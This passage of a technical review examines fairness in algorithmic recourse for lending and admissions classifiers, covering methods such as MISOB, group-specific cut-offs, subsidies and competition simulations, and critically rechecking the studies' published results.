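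They then trained linear classifiers on 2019 income records of about 251,000 Californians. With a classifier trained only for accuracy, the recourse cost was 2.23 units higher for Black people than for white people. Requiring Black people's acceptance rate to be at least as high as white people's cut the gap to 1.12. A classifier trained to close the gap itself reduced it to 0.04, but it accepted Black people at a rate 24 percentage points higher than white people, and its accuracy was 82% instead of 84%. The sizes of these gaps depend on Keswani and Celis's assumption that the cost of every change is twice as high for Black people. They based this on research showing that some groups face greater barriers, such as in getting credit, but did not measure the difference.

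### Lowering the highest burden

A lender can close a gap in burden between groups by raising the lower burden, so the gap can be misleading. The table illustrates this with the credit card company's expected recourse costs at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 below the average income | $170 | $0 | $170 |
| The average income | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
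| $40,000 above the average income | $40,170 | $40,000 | $170 |

If we judge fairness by the gap, refusing almost everyone is as fair as approving almost everyone, and both are much fairer than the rule that makes no mistakes.

Barrainkua and colleagues recommend looking at the highest burden in any group as well as the gap:

max B(s) over all groups s

They call this a Rawlsian perspective, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. By this standard, refusing almost everyone ranks last on the costs in the table. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that burden should ideally be zero, so a lender should try to reduce it for every group instead of making it equal.

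On its own, this standard would favour approving everyone, since nobody would then need recourse. A lender therefore has to weigh it against accuracy. The standard also permits large inequalities. If two groups start with burdens of 5 and 5, a change that brings them to 4 and 1 counts as an improvement. Allowing this seems right for loans when credit is plentiful, because the second group's gain takes nothing from the first. It is harder to accept when the two groups compete for the same jobs.

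### Giving more weight to people refused by mistake

Barrainkua and colleagues designed a training method called MISOB, short for minimax social burden, which works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each qualified person it rejects, run a recourse search and record the cost b. Everyone else has b = 0.
3. Give each person i a weight of 1 + αN × bᵢ / Σb, where N is the number of people, Σb is the total cost, and α sets the strength of the adjustment.
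4. Train again, multiplying each person's prediction error by their weight, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are 100 people, α is 0.3, and the classifier has rejected three qualified people whose costs are 1, 2 and 7. Their weights are 4, 7 and 22, and everyone else's weight is 1. The classifier can now reduce its total error most by accepting the person whose cost is 7.

The extra weight always adds up to αN (30 here), however small the total burden is. If only one qualified person were still rejected, that person would have a weight of 31, even if they were just short of acceptance. Training could then change the classifier a lot just to accept someone unusual, or someone whose outcome the lender had recorded wrongly.

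MISOB's weights do not depend on group membership, so despite its name, it does not identify the group with the highest burden. It helps that group only if its members are the ones with long routes. The advantage is that a developer can train the classifier without knowing anyone's race or sex. An auditor who has this information can later check any group, including combinations such as Black women.

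### Results on the census records

Barrainkua and colleagues tested MISOB on the Adult records with a small neural network, setting α to 0.3 and averaging over ten random splits of the data. They compared it with ordinary training and with Hardt and colleagues' repair for equal opportunity, which randomly reverses some of a finished classifier's decisions until the groups' true positive rates match. The table gives the results for recourse found with Wachter and colleagues' method. "Highest" and "lowest" refer to the worst-off group in each comparison.

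| Groups | Method | Accuracy | Highest burden | Burden gap | Lowest true positive rate | Lowest acceptance rate | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Ordinary | 0.81 | 1.28 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Race | Equal-opportunity repair | 0.80 | 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Race | MISOB | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Sex | Ordinary | 0.81 | 1.29 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
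| Sex | Equal-opportunity repair | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sex | MISOB | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

With race, MISOB cut the highest burden by more than a third and more than doubled the lowest true positive rate, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers also tried two other search methods and grouped people by race and sex together, which made nine comparisons in all. The highest burden fell and the lowest true positive rate rose in all nine. (One formula in the paper defines the worst group's burden as the minimum across groups, presumably by mistake. If the table follows that formula, the highest burden with race fell from 1.29 to 0.95, which is still a clear improvement.)

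The gap in acceptance rates grew in all nine comparisons and the gap in burden grew in six. With sex as the protected attribute, both groups gained, as Barrainkua and colleagues intended, but the lowest acceptance rate rose from 6% to 10% while the other group's rose from 13% to 27%. A more accurate classifier would tend to produce this pattern, since about 11% of the women and 30% of the men in the Adult records earn more than $50,000.

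The results provide less evidence about recourse than they seem to. Dividing a group's burden by the share of its qualified people who were refused gives the average effort those refused people needed to be accepted. When the groups were defined by race, the ordinary classifier refused between 65% and 73% of the qualified people in each group, and those refused in the group with the highest burden needed about 1.8 to 2.0 units of effort on average. MISOB refused between 39% and 41%, and the average was about 1.9 to 2.0. MISOB therefore lowered the burden by refusing fewer qualified people, and did not reduce the effort needed by those it still refused.

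That benefits the people it accepted, but a simpler method might have achieved the same. The ordinary classifier rejected most qualified people, so giving every qualified person the same extra weight, or lowering the cut-off, would also have reduced the burden. Barrainkua and colleagues did not compare their method with either of these, so it is unclear whether weighting people by their cost of recourse adds anything. They found that setting α above 0.5 could reduce accuracy.

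An extended version of the paper reports that MISOB also lowered the highest burden on German credit records and on Give Me Some Credit. These tests are less informative because the classifiers were inaccurate. About 70% of the people in the German data have good credit, so approving everyone would be 70% accurate, but no classifier exceeded 67%. In one case the highest burden fell from 1.14 to 0.11 while the lowest acceptance rate rose from 75% to 91%, so much of the improvement came from approving nearly everyone. The Give Me Some Credit sample was evenly split between good and bad outcomes, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 59%, little better than a coin toss.

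### Does equal opportunity make recourse worse?

Barrainkua and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions can make recourse worse, because the equal-opportunity repair raised the highest burden. With sex as the protected attribute and a different search method, the highest burden rose from 4.73 to 24.46.

However, the repaired classifier's true positive rate and acceptance rate were 0.00 for both sexes. It satisfied equal opportunity by accepting almost nobody. Burden had to rise because nearly every qualified person now needed recourse, as they would under any classifier that rejected nearly everyone.

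The race results have a similar problem. The lowest true positive rate averaged 0.37 over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Ten numbers between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if almost all are close to 0 or 1, so in each run the repaired classifier seems to have accepted either almost everyone or almost no one. The reported accuracy of 0.80 does not fit either case. About 24% of people in the Adult records earn more than $50,000, so accepting everybody would be about 24% accurate and accepting nobody about 76%.

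A less drastic change would have equalised the rates. The ordinary classifier accepted 32% of the qualified people of one sex and 40% of the other, so rejecting a fifth of the accepted qualified people in the second group would have lowered its rate to 32%. The experiment therefore does not show how equal opportunity affects recourse when a lender applies it sensibly. The weaker claim, that fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse, does not depend on this experiment. It follows from the formula for social burden, and experiments by Keswani and Celis and by Cavus and Yardimci support it.

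There is still reason to expect this kind of repair to harm recourse, because it reverses decisions at random. It can refuse an applicant whose profile the original classifier would accept. That person's distance to the decision boundary is zero, so their measured recourse effort may be zero too, but they have nothing to change and can only apply again and hope to be accepted. Someone below the boundary could also pay off all the debt the lender asked them to and then be refused by chance.

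## Can predictions and recourse be made fair together?

Earlier examples showed that fair predictions and fair recourse do not imply each other, but a lender might still find a rule that achieves both. The credit card company is a simple test case because it uses a single feature and starts with perfect predictions. Incomes vary twice as much in group 0 as in group 1, and the company can change only its cut-off.

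### Moving one cut-off

Let c be the cut-off, measured from the average income, and let σ be a group's standard deviation. With z = c/σ, the average shortfall among the group's rejected members is

σ × [z + φ(z) / Φ(z)]

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the group below the cut-off. At a cut-off of zero the bracket is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798, which gives the familiar $8,000 and $16,000. The table applies the formula to five cut-offs. A decision is wrong if the company approves someone with a below-average income or refuses someone with an above-average one, and the groups are the same size.

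| Cut-off, from average income | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Average shortfall, group 0 | Average shortfall, group 1 | Gap | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$40,000 | 98% | nearly 100% | $7,500 | $2,300 | $5,200 | 49% |
| −$20,000 | 84% | 98% | $10,500 | $3,700 | $6,800 | 41% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $16,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 0% |
| +$20,000 | 16% | 2% | $25,800 | $20,600 | $5,200 | 41% |
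| +$40,000 | 2% | nearly 0% | $41,100 | $40,000 | $1,100 | 49% |

The gap between the groups' average shortfalls is widest at a cut-off of zero, the only cut-off at which every decision is correct. Raising the cut-off by a dollar raises a group's average shortfall by less than a dollar, because the newly rejected people fall just below the line. The size of the increase depends only on z, which is the same for both groups at a cut-off of zero, so the two averages rise at the same rate there. Moving the cut-off in either direction narrows the gap, slowly at first. At a cut-off $10,000 above the average, the gap is only about $700 smaller, and 27% of decisions are wrong.

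The gap disappears only if the company refuses or approves everyone, and it shrinks much more slowly as the cut-off falls than as it rises. When the cut-off is far below the average income, the gap is roughly 3/|c|, so reducing it to $1,100 would take a cut-off $270,000 below the average. If the average is $50,000, that cut-off is −$220,000, and the company would be approving everyone long before it got that low.

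### A cut-off for each group

The company could instead use a different cut-off for each group, if it were willing to treat people with the same income differently. One option is to leave group 1's cut-off at zero, so that its rejected members stay $8,000 short, and to lower group 0's until its average matches. This requires

2 × [z + φ(z) / Φ(z)] = 0.798

so the bracket must equal 0.399. It is 0.404 at z = −1.75 and 0.397 at z = −1.80, and it reaches 0.399 at about z = −1.787. Group 0's cut-off is twice that, −3.57, or $35,700 below the average income.

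The other option is to leave group 0's cut-off at zero and raise group 1's until its rejected members are also 1.596 units short on average. Their average shortfall is 1.563 at a cut-off of z = 1.40 and 1.600 at z = 1.45, so the cut-off must be about 1.44, or $14,400 above the average.

| | Refused, group 0 | Refused, group 1 | Average shortfall in both groups | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
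| Lower group 0's cut-off to −$35,700 | 4% | 50% | $8,000 | 23% |
| Raise group 1's cut-off to +$14,400 | 50% | 93% | $16,000 | 21% |

The first option gives cards to 93% of the people in group 0 who do not deserve them. The second refuses 85% of the deserving people in group 1. It also puts everyone in group 1 whom the company had already rejected $14,400 further from approval. The average distance for rejected people in group 1 rises by only $8,000, because the newly rejected people are closer to the line. Compromises between the two make more mistakes than either, up to 28%.

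The most accurate way to equalise recourse here is therefore to use the higher cut-off for group 1, which helps nobody. A developer would choose it if they looked for the most accurate classifier that meets the condition set by Gupta and colleagues, with separate cut-offs allowed and a tolerance of zero.

Both options violate demographic parity, as would any other pair of cut-offs that equalised the average shortfalls. To approve the same share of each group, the company must set both cut-offs at the same z. The bracket is then the same for both groups, and since group 0's σ is twice as large, its average shortfall is always twice group 1's. Equalised odds fails too, because half of each group deserves a card, so equal error rates would mean equal approval rates. Equal opportunity and equal recourse can be satisfied together. The lower cut-off for group 0 equalises recourse and approves every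 deserving person in both groups, but it also approves many undeserving people.

The conflict comes from the difference in spread. Suppose instead that both groups' incomes have a standard deviation of $10,000, but group 0's average is $10,000 lower. A single cut-off at group 1's average approves 50% of group 1 and 16% of group 0. Rejected applicants fall short by an average of $8,000 in group 1 and $12,900 in group 0. Lowering group 0's cut-off by $10,000 equalises both the approval rates and the shortfalls, so the same change improves predictive and recourse fairness. If both groups need the same income to repay, though, the company would be wrong about 34% of group 0. A lender that finds the two kinds of fairness in conflict should therefore check whether one group is further from approval overall or only has more people far below the cut-off.

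### Changing incomes instead of the rule

Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose leaving the company's rule alone and changing the circumstances it responds to. They call this a societal intervention, and give subsidies and tax breaks for particular groups as examples. In group 0, a person's income is X = 2U, where U is the unobserved factor that follows a standard bell curve. The subsidy adds 1.5 units to the income of everyone in that group whose U is below −0.75:

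X := 2U + 1.5 if U < −0.75, and X := 2U otherwise

A U of −0.75 means an income $15,000 below the cut-off, so the subsidy pays $15,000 to everyone who is at least that far short. The payment raises no recipient above the cut-off. The researchers set this limit to leave the company's decisions unchanged.

The effect on the gap follows in three steps:

1. The share of group 0 with U below −0.75 is 22.7%. That is 45.3% of its rejected members.
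2. Paying 1.5 units to 45.3% of them cuts the average shortfall by 0.68, from 1.60 to 0.92.
3. Group 1's average is still 0.80, so the gap falls from 0.80 to 0.12.

In dollars, the gap falls from $8,000 to $1,200, so the researchers slightly overstate the result when they say that the subsidy makes the extra income needed the same for both groups. A different threshold would not close the remaining gap. If the subsidy is always the largest that keeps recipients below the line, a threshold of −0.5 cuts the gap by 0.62 and a threshold of −1 cuts it by 0.63, and −0.75 is almost exactly the best choice.

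The subsidy costs about $340,000 for every 100 members of group 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest choosing the subsidy with the best trade-off between cost and benefit. But in this example, every subsidy that leaves its recipients below the line has the same ratio of cost to benefit, since each dollar paid to a rejected person reduces the group's total shortfall by one dollar. Closing the gap completely costs about $400,000 per 100 members, for example by paying each rejected person half of their shortfall.

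Who receives the money does vary. Under the flat payment, someone who was $15,100 short ends up $100 short, while someone who was $14,000 short receives nothing and is now far behind. More than half of the group's rejected members get nothing. Paying everyone half of their shortfall would keep people in their original order. The researchers also consider giving the subsidy to a random share of those eligible, which makes sense if payments have a minimum size and the budget is fixed. If half of them were chosen, the gap would still be about $4,600.

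### Who pays

Changing the classifier puts the cost on the lender, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, because a bank may have to offer cards to people it would otherwise refuse. A public subsidy moves the cost to taxpayers. There is a good case for a subsidy when the lender's rule is accurate and the inequality arose elsewhere, in schools or the labour market. The case is much weaker for the insurer that treats owning a minivan as a sign of low risk, because it could close the gap by correcting its own rule and the public has no reason to pay for minivans.

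Even in the credit card example, the subsidy is an expensive way to make recourse fairer. Income is counted yearly, so the government would have to repeat the payment each year until recipients reapplied. Recipients would still have to raise their income by some other means to get a card. A payment of $15,000 a year would presumably improve their lives far more than a shorter route to a credit card would, and a government prepared to spend that much should judge the policy by those larger effects.

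The subsidy also excludes group 1, where 7% of people are at least $15,000 short. They receive nothing, while people in group 0 with the same incomes are paid. Extending the subsidy to everyone that far below the line would help the poorest members of group 1 too, and would cost another $100,000 per 100 members of that group. But it would also shorten group 1's average route, so the gap would be $3,200 instead of $1,200. Judged only by the gap, the broader subsidy is worse, even though it helps more people.

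Von Kügelgen and colleagues question whether such a policy should cover everyone in a group, since some people might be unable to pay their card statements, and the costs would fall on them, the bank and society. They suggest choosing whom to help based on the gap between a person and their counterfactual twin, which would involve all the difficulties of computing a twin.

### When the lender sets both the subsidy and the bar

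These calculations assume that the rule does not change in response. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) model a lender that pays the subsidy itself and can then adjust its cut-off. People can raise their scores without becoming better qualified, for example by paying for test preparation, and doing so costs a disadvantaged group more. The lender must use one cut-off for both groups.

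They prove by example that a subsidy can leave some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off. In the example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and being accepted is worth 1. Members of the advantaged group are qualified if they score at least 0.4, and members of the disadvantaged group if they score at least 0.3. Without a subsidy, the lender's best cut-off is 0.398. Reaching it is worthwhile for everyone qualified in the disadvantaged group and for nobody unqualified, but some unqualified members of the advantaged group are also accepted.

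If the lender can subsidise the disadvantaged group, only the lender gains. It pays 44% of that group's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546, which keeps out all the unqualified members of the advantaged group. The higher cut-off also shuts out qualified members of the disadvantaged group with scores between 0.3 and 0.348, and those who still get in bear higher costs than before. By the example's cost formula, a person who starts at 0.35 bears a cost of 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it, because the higher cut-off adds more to the cost than the subsidy takes off.

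This proves that the harm can occur, but it doesn't always. A lender can prevent it by committing to classify people as it did before the subsidy. The result also depends on the assumption that the effort is wasted, which is more realistic for test preparation than for paying off debt.

### Paying for real qualifications

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, model the opposite case, in which people pay to become qualified and the institution then updates its rule. Someone invests if

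reward × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost

Being qualified improves a person's chance of acceptance by the difference between the two rates for their group. If an institution's rule is bad at recognising qualified people in one group, fewer people in that group will invest in becoming qualified.

An invented case shows how this interacts with subsidies. Each group has a rule that judges its members perfectly but misjudges a quarter of the other group. The difference in rates for the misjudged group is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Acceptance is worth 0.8, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the advantaged group and from 0 to 2.5 in the disadvantaged group. The institution gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one, so it fits its rule to the group with more qualified members. The table gives the share of each group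 that becomes qualified once everything has settled.

| Policy | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 16% | 80% |
| One rule, and a subsidy that halves the disadvantaged group's costs | 32% or 64% | 80% or 40% |
| A rule for each group | 32% | 80% |
| A rule for each group, and the subsidy | 64% | 80% |

With one rule for both groups, the subsidy always helps the disadvantaged group, but there are now two stable outcomes. In one of them, the institution fits its rule to the disadvantaged group and misjudges the advantaged group. Liu and colleagues accept that the subsidy may harm the advantaged group, but suggest that the result is arguably still more equitable. Separate rules avoid this harm.

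Separate rules help in this model because the same features mean different things in the two groups, so a rule for each group corrects mistakes. At the credit card company, an income means the same thing whoever earns it, so a cut-off for each group can only add mistakes. Liu and colleagues also show that separate rules can backfire when no rule judges a group accurately. A group with few qualified members may then face a stricter rule, which discourages its members from investing.

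### What standard repairs did to recourse

Many lenders already adjust their training data to make predictions fairer. Cavus and Yardimci ran the most direct test of how those adjustments affect recourse. They compared 3,357 recommendations in all, covering up to 50 rejected people in each of two groups for every combination of dataset, model and search method.

They then retrained the models on data altered in one of three ways. Reweighting gives more weight to people whose combination of group and outcome is under-represented. Uniform resampling repeats records from under-represented groups until the groups are balanced. Preferential resampling duplicates or removes records close to the decision boundary, where the model is least certain.

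The researchers count a model as fair on a criterion if the ratio between the groups' rates is between 0.80 and 1.25. The table shows how many of the 15 combinations of model and dataset were fair. The last column shows one of their recourse measures, the average gap in what they call minimality, which is how far a recommended profile clears the model's cut-off.

| Repair | Acceptance rates fair | True positive rates fair | Both fair | Minimality gap |
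|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0.200 |
| Reweighting | 8 | 12 | 8 | 0.234 |
| Uniform resampling | 8 | 14 | 8 | 0.270 |
| Preferential resampling | 14 | 11 | 10 | 0.093 |

Reweighting and uniform resampling made predictions somewhat fairer and recourse slightly less fair. Uniform resampling raised the average gap in distance to 0.0125, slightly more than reweighting did. Preferential resampling did best on acceptance rates and on the minimality gap, and the researchers say it also lowered the gap in how many features people must change, to 0.144. They recommend it for improving the fairness of both predictions and recourse.

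That recommendation goes further than the results support. A clearance margin doesn't measure effort, since two people can make equally large changes and clear the cut-off by different amounts. The one with the larger margin may be better off, because a small error is less likely to get their next application rejected. The differences between the repairs were also not statistically significant for either the minimality gap (p = 0.58) or the number of features changed (p = 0.71).

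Making acceptance rates more equal also made true positive rates less equal. On the Adult census records, preferential resampling brought women's acceptance rate from about a third of men's to rough equality. But the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's, which had been about 0.92 and within the fair range, rose to between 1.61 and 1.77 depending on the model, so the models were now much better at recognising high-earning women than high-earning men. This is hard to avoid when about 11% of the women and 30% of the men have high incomes. A model that accepts 20% of each sex could find every high-earning woman but at most two-thirds of the high-earning men.

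The differences in distance have better statistical support (p = 0.0016), but they are tiny. On a dataset with ten features, the rise of 0.0045 under reweighting equals moving one feature by an extra 4.5% of its range. The p-value is also too low. The test statistic was 15.29, but it cannot exceed 15 with five datasets and four treatments, so the researchers presumably treated several results from each dataset as independent, which they are not.

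Part of the rise may have a simple explanation. On the home equity loans, the group that the study treats as disadvantaged has credit histories shorter than 15 years, and before any repair the models gave it favourable predictions about 1.7 times as often as the other group. Reweighting cut this to between 1.1 and 1.3. If those figures are right, the repair took acceptances away from the supposedly disadvantaged group, and it would be no surprise if its members then had further to go. (Short histories rarely help borrowers, so the researchers may have coded the outcome the other way round.)

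### How much of the gap comes from the search

The measured gaps also depended on the search method. They were largest with What-If, which picks the most similar accepted person in the training data. They were close to zero with MOC, which evolves a population of invented profiles and keeps those that best balance several aims, including closeness to the applicant. The researchers then chose the closest of these profiles. The third method, NICE, starts from a similar accepted person and copies that person's features into the applicant's profile one at a time, trying to change as few as possible.

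Cavus and Yardimci attribute the difference to the density of the data. If a dataset has few accepted people who resemble the rejected members of one group, What-If will match those members with someone distant, even when the model would accept a much closer profile that nobody in the data has. The statistical support is again weaker than it appears, because the reported test statistic for the clearance margin was 11.09, and the maximum with five datasets is 10.

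The explanation is plausible, and it changes how to read the results for the repairs, which average over all three searches. A repair could raise the average just by changing which accepted people What-If could find, without moving the decision boundary away from anyone. An auditor who wants to know whether fair predictions harm recourse should therefore compare the models using a search that comes close to the true minimum, and report the other searches separately as a test of the advice tools. MOC is the best of the three for this, but its near-zero gaps don't prove that the models treat the groups alike, since some of its short routes may be impossible for real people.

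### The same decision for different reasons

A credit model can have equal error rates across groups and still rely on different features when it assesses people from each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2025) test for this in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* by matching each person with someone from the other group who has the same true outcome and the most similar finances. They then compute how much each feature contributed to each person's score and rate the difference between the two patterns from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). They call it hidden bias when a matched pair gets the same decision for different reasons.

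On the Adult records, a method that builds fairness constraints into training cut the gap in error rates from 0.124 to 0.048, but the share of people affected by hidden bias rose from 68% to 93%. On American mortgage data from 2024, an ordinary neural network had almost no gap in error rates (0.006) but relied on different features for the two people in about half of the matched pairs. These shares probably exaggerate the problem, because matched people still differ in ways that would change the features' contributions even under an identical rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

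This matters for recourse because the features that drive a person's score are also the ones worth changing. If a lender's model relies on credit score for men and length of employment for women, a rejected man may be able to raise his credit score within months, while a rejected woman has to wait years. But using the same features for everyone doesn't make recourse equal. The credit card company judges everybody by income alone, so it would score at or near zero on this test, yet rejected members of group 0 would still be twice as far from approval.

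Popoola and Sheppard also train models with a penalty for inconsistent reasoning, and conclude that consistency tends to produce fair outcomes as a side effect. As evidence, they report that adding only this penalty reduced the gap in error rates between groups to exactly zero in a model of the German credit data. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ignores correct refusals, was 0.8235. Since 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks, a model that approves everyone would get exactly this score. It would also have equal error rates in every group, and nobody would need recourse.

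## Repeated applications and limited places

Every measure so far relies on a fixed cut-off that applicants need to reach only once. This suits a lender with plenty of money. A school with 30 places can't accept everyone who reaches last year's standard, so its cut-off depends on who else applies. If one group's members usually start further behind, they may have to apply more times and compete with new applicants each time.

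Almost all the evidence on this comes from simulations. Real cut-offs do change. For example, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, point to changes in how selective American universities are. But Bell and colleagues know of no public data on real people acting on recourse, so even researchers who start from real records have to make assumptions about how people respond to a refusal.

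### A cut-off that moves

Fonseca and his co-authors simulated applicants who compete for 10 places in each round:

1. A model scores every applicant.
2. The 10 highest scorers get places and leave. The lowest score among them becomes the cut-off.
3. Everyone else receives advice on how to reach that cut-off with the least effort.
4. Some of them act on the advice, and between 8 and 12 newcomers join for the next round.

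Each simulation started with 100 applicants and ran for 50 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting 20 times. They measured what they call recourse reliability:

reliability = (returning applicants who reached the last cut-off and got a place) / (all returning applicants who reached the last cut-off)

An invented example shows why reliability can be low. Suppose there are ten places in each round, and half of the 90 people rejected in the first round raise their scores exactly to the cut-off. If one of ten newcomers beats the cut-off, 45 people compete for the other nine places, and reliability is 20%. The 36 who miss out stay at the cut-off. If half of the 54 people below it catch up before the next round, 63 people compete for nine places, and reliability falls to 14%.

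The simulation showed the same pattern when people who acted matched the advice exactly. The cut-off barely moved, but reliability tended to fall in every setting. Reliability was close to zero when about half or more of the rejected applicants acted each time and at least nine newcomers arrived.

In other versions, people could do more or less than the advice recommended, and the cut-off usually rose or fell over time. When it rises, some people do everything the advice asked and are still refused. When it falls, people who follow the advice are accepted but have worked harder than necessary. Only a few combinations of settings produced reliable advice.

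Reliability was generally lower when acting on the advice was easier, because more people did it. The paper's summary mistakenly describes the higher settings as harder, although they are easier by the paper's own definition. Making recourse easier for everyone helps if the lender can approve everyone who qualifies, but it mostly adds competitors when places are limited.

### Effort and rounds until acceptance

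Bell and colleagues used this kind of simulation to compare an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Their first measure, effort-to-recourse, covers the members of a group who were refused at least once and later got a place. It averages all the effort those people made over every round:

effort-to-recourse = total effort of a group's successful reapplicants / number of successful reapplicants

The researchers divide the disadvantaged group's figure by the advantaged group's, and treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. For time-to-recourse, the average number of rounds between a person's first refusal and their acceptance, they subtract one group's figure from the other's. Unlike the cost of recourse, these two measures reflect what people went through before they were accepted, including failed attempts.

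The simulation began with 1,000 applicants. In each of 20 rounds, the 100 highest scorers got places, and 100 newcomers arrived for the next round. The strongest applicants in both groups were alike, but the disadvantaged group's weaker applicants started up to three standard deviations behind the advantaged group's. Between rounds, rejected applicants could improve their scores by random amounts. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

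When the two groups started equal and made equal efforts, they needed the same total effort and almost the same time. At a starting gap of one standard deviation, successful reapplicants from the disadvantaged group had made 1.21 times the effort of those from the other group and taken 0.65 more rounds. At three standard deviations, they had made 1.64 times the effort and taken 1.57 more rounds, which is about three-quarters of a school year if Anne and Dawn's school accepts applications every semester. Acceptance rates were close to demographic parity at every starting gap, so an auditor who checked only those rates would have missed these differences.

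When members of the disadvantaged group made twice as much effort per round and the starting gap was at its largest, they were accepted only 0.17 rounds sooner than the advantaged group. Bell and colleagues conclude that effort alone may not overcome a worse start.

Their paper also claims to prove that the effort ratio is proportional to how hard the groups work per round, but in the results, doubling the disadvantaged group's effort per round with no starting gap raised the ratio only from 1.00 to 1.06. The proof assumes that everyone works for the same number of rounds, but people who improve faster are accepted sooner, so their total effort is about the same. The ratio therefore depends more on how much people had to improve than on how hard they worked each round.

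Both measures leave out people who never get in. By the end of the simulation, 2,900 people had applied for 2,000 places, so 900 were still waiting. Bell and colleagues report that including wasted effort did not change their findings. Including it could matter elsewhere, for example if most of the people still waiting came from one group.

### Choosing within groups

As a remedy, Bell and colleagues propose dividing the places between groups in proportion to their size and giving each group's places to its highest scorers. If 600 of 1,000 applicants belong to one group, that group gets 60 of the 100 places. They call this circumstance-normalized selection, and it follows Roemer's idea of comparing people only with others in similar circumstances.

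They compared it with counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the model instead. This method adds improved versions of rejected people's profiles to the training data and retrains the model, which tends to move the decision boundary towards those people.

The table gives results for the largest starting gap. Each cell lists the effort ratio, followed by how many more rounds the disadvantaged group needed.

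| Effort per round | No remedy | Within-group selection | Data augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.64 / 1.57 | 1.21 / 0.04 | 1.24 / 2.48 | 1.06 / 0.02 |
| Advantaged group makes twice as much | 1.43 / 2.53 | 0.98 / −0.03 | 1.17 / 3.30 | 0.95 / −0.05 |
| Disadvantaged group makes twice as much | 1.61 / −0.17 | 1.67 / −0.05 | 1.19 / 0.93 | 1.18 / 0.03 |

Within-group selection almost eliminated the difference in waiting times. It also made the effort ratio much fairer, except when the disadvantaged group worked harder. The researchers write that it still helped in that case, but their table shows the ratio getting worse at every starting gap.

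The clearest example is the case with no starting gap. Without any remedy, the harder-working disadvantaged group got in 1.34 rounds sooner than the other group and spent 6% more effort per success. Under within-group selection, its members competed mainly with one another, so they got in just 0.10 rounds sooner and spent 37% more effort. The rule was intended to reward effort, but it removed most of the benefit of working harder. Within-group selection therefore suits gaps that come from unequal starting points better than gaps that come from unequal effort, and a school that sees only test scores cannot easily tell which kind of gap it has.

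Data augmentation reduced the effort ratio in all three cases in the table, but it made the disadvantaged group's wait longer relative to the advantaged group's. Bell and colleagues suspect that a closer boundary lets more people cross it, which increases competition for the same 100 places. They recommend using both remedies unless waiting time is the only concern.

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) published the work as *How Much Effort Is Enough?*, again concluding that their intervention reduces disparities. They call the approach effort-aware fairness, a name Nguyen and colleagues use for a different measure.

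Selecting within groups also means turning away some people with higher scores. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this but do not measure the loss. In a gifted programme, the loss may be small if Dawn can keep up with the lessons. A lender with limited funds would need to know how many more of its borrowers would default, and the simulation cannot show this because it does not model repayment or default.

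### Advising people to aim higher

An institution that expects its cut-off to rise could advise people to aim above the current one, but this can't help everybody. Suppose a lender approves the top 40% in every round. Even if the rejected 60% took every place in the next round, only two-thirds of them would get in. If the lender approved 10%, at most one in nine of the rejected applicants would get in.

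In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) designed a method that chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. He tested it on four real datasets and two synthetic ones, assuming that everyone who received advice followed it. When people were advised to reach the old cut-off, they spent effort but were not accepted in significantly greater numbers than if they had done nothing.

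Higher targets worked better but required more effort. Personal targets got the most people accepted, while a single higher target for everyone often got more people accepted relative to the effort required. For example, with Californian income records and a generous limit on effort, each approach got about half of the rejected people accepted, but the average effort was 1.11 with personal targets and 0.61 with the common one.

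Advising fewer people can prevent wasted effort. In one synthetic test, Jabbari kept the targets the same but extended the advice to everyone who could reach their target. The average effort rose by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but the share accepted rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. The effort of people who acted but were not accepted more than doubled.

The choice of whom to advise can be unequal, however. On the Adult census records, the method advised 84% of the rejected men who could have reached the old cut-off, but 67% of the rejected women who could have. Compared with doing nothing, following the advice raised the share of rejected men who got accepted by 23 percentage points, and the share of rejected women by 11.

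The average effort of recourse would not show this, because it was 0.276 for rejected men and 0.161 for rejected women. Women's average was lower partly because the method advised fewer of them. Dividing the average effort by the gain in acceptance gives about 1.2 units for each additional man accepted and 1.4 for each additional woman. Jabbari's method does not aim for equality between groups, and he points out that optimising the totals does not produce it.

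Telling someone not to try also takes a decision away from them. Fonseca and his co-authors suggest that institutions measure how reliable their advice has been and tell applicants how uncertain it is. Someone with a one-in-nine chance may still want to try, especially if the effort would be useful anyway, as a better maths score would be for Dawn.

### Advice that expires

Advice can fail even without competition, because people's circumstances change while they act on it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is refused a loan and advised to get a degree. By the time she finishes, her other features may have changed, and the degree may no longer be enough.

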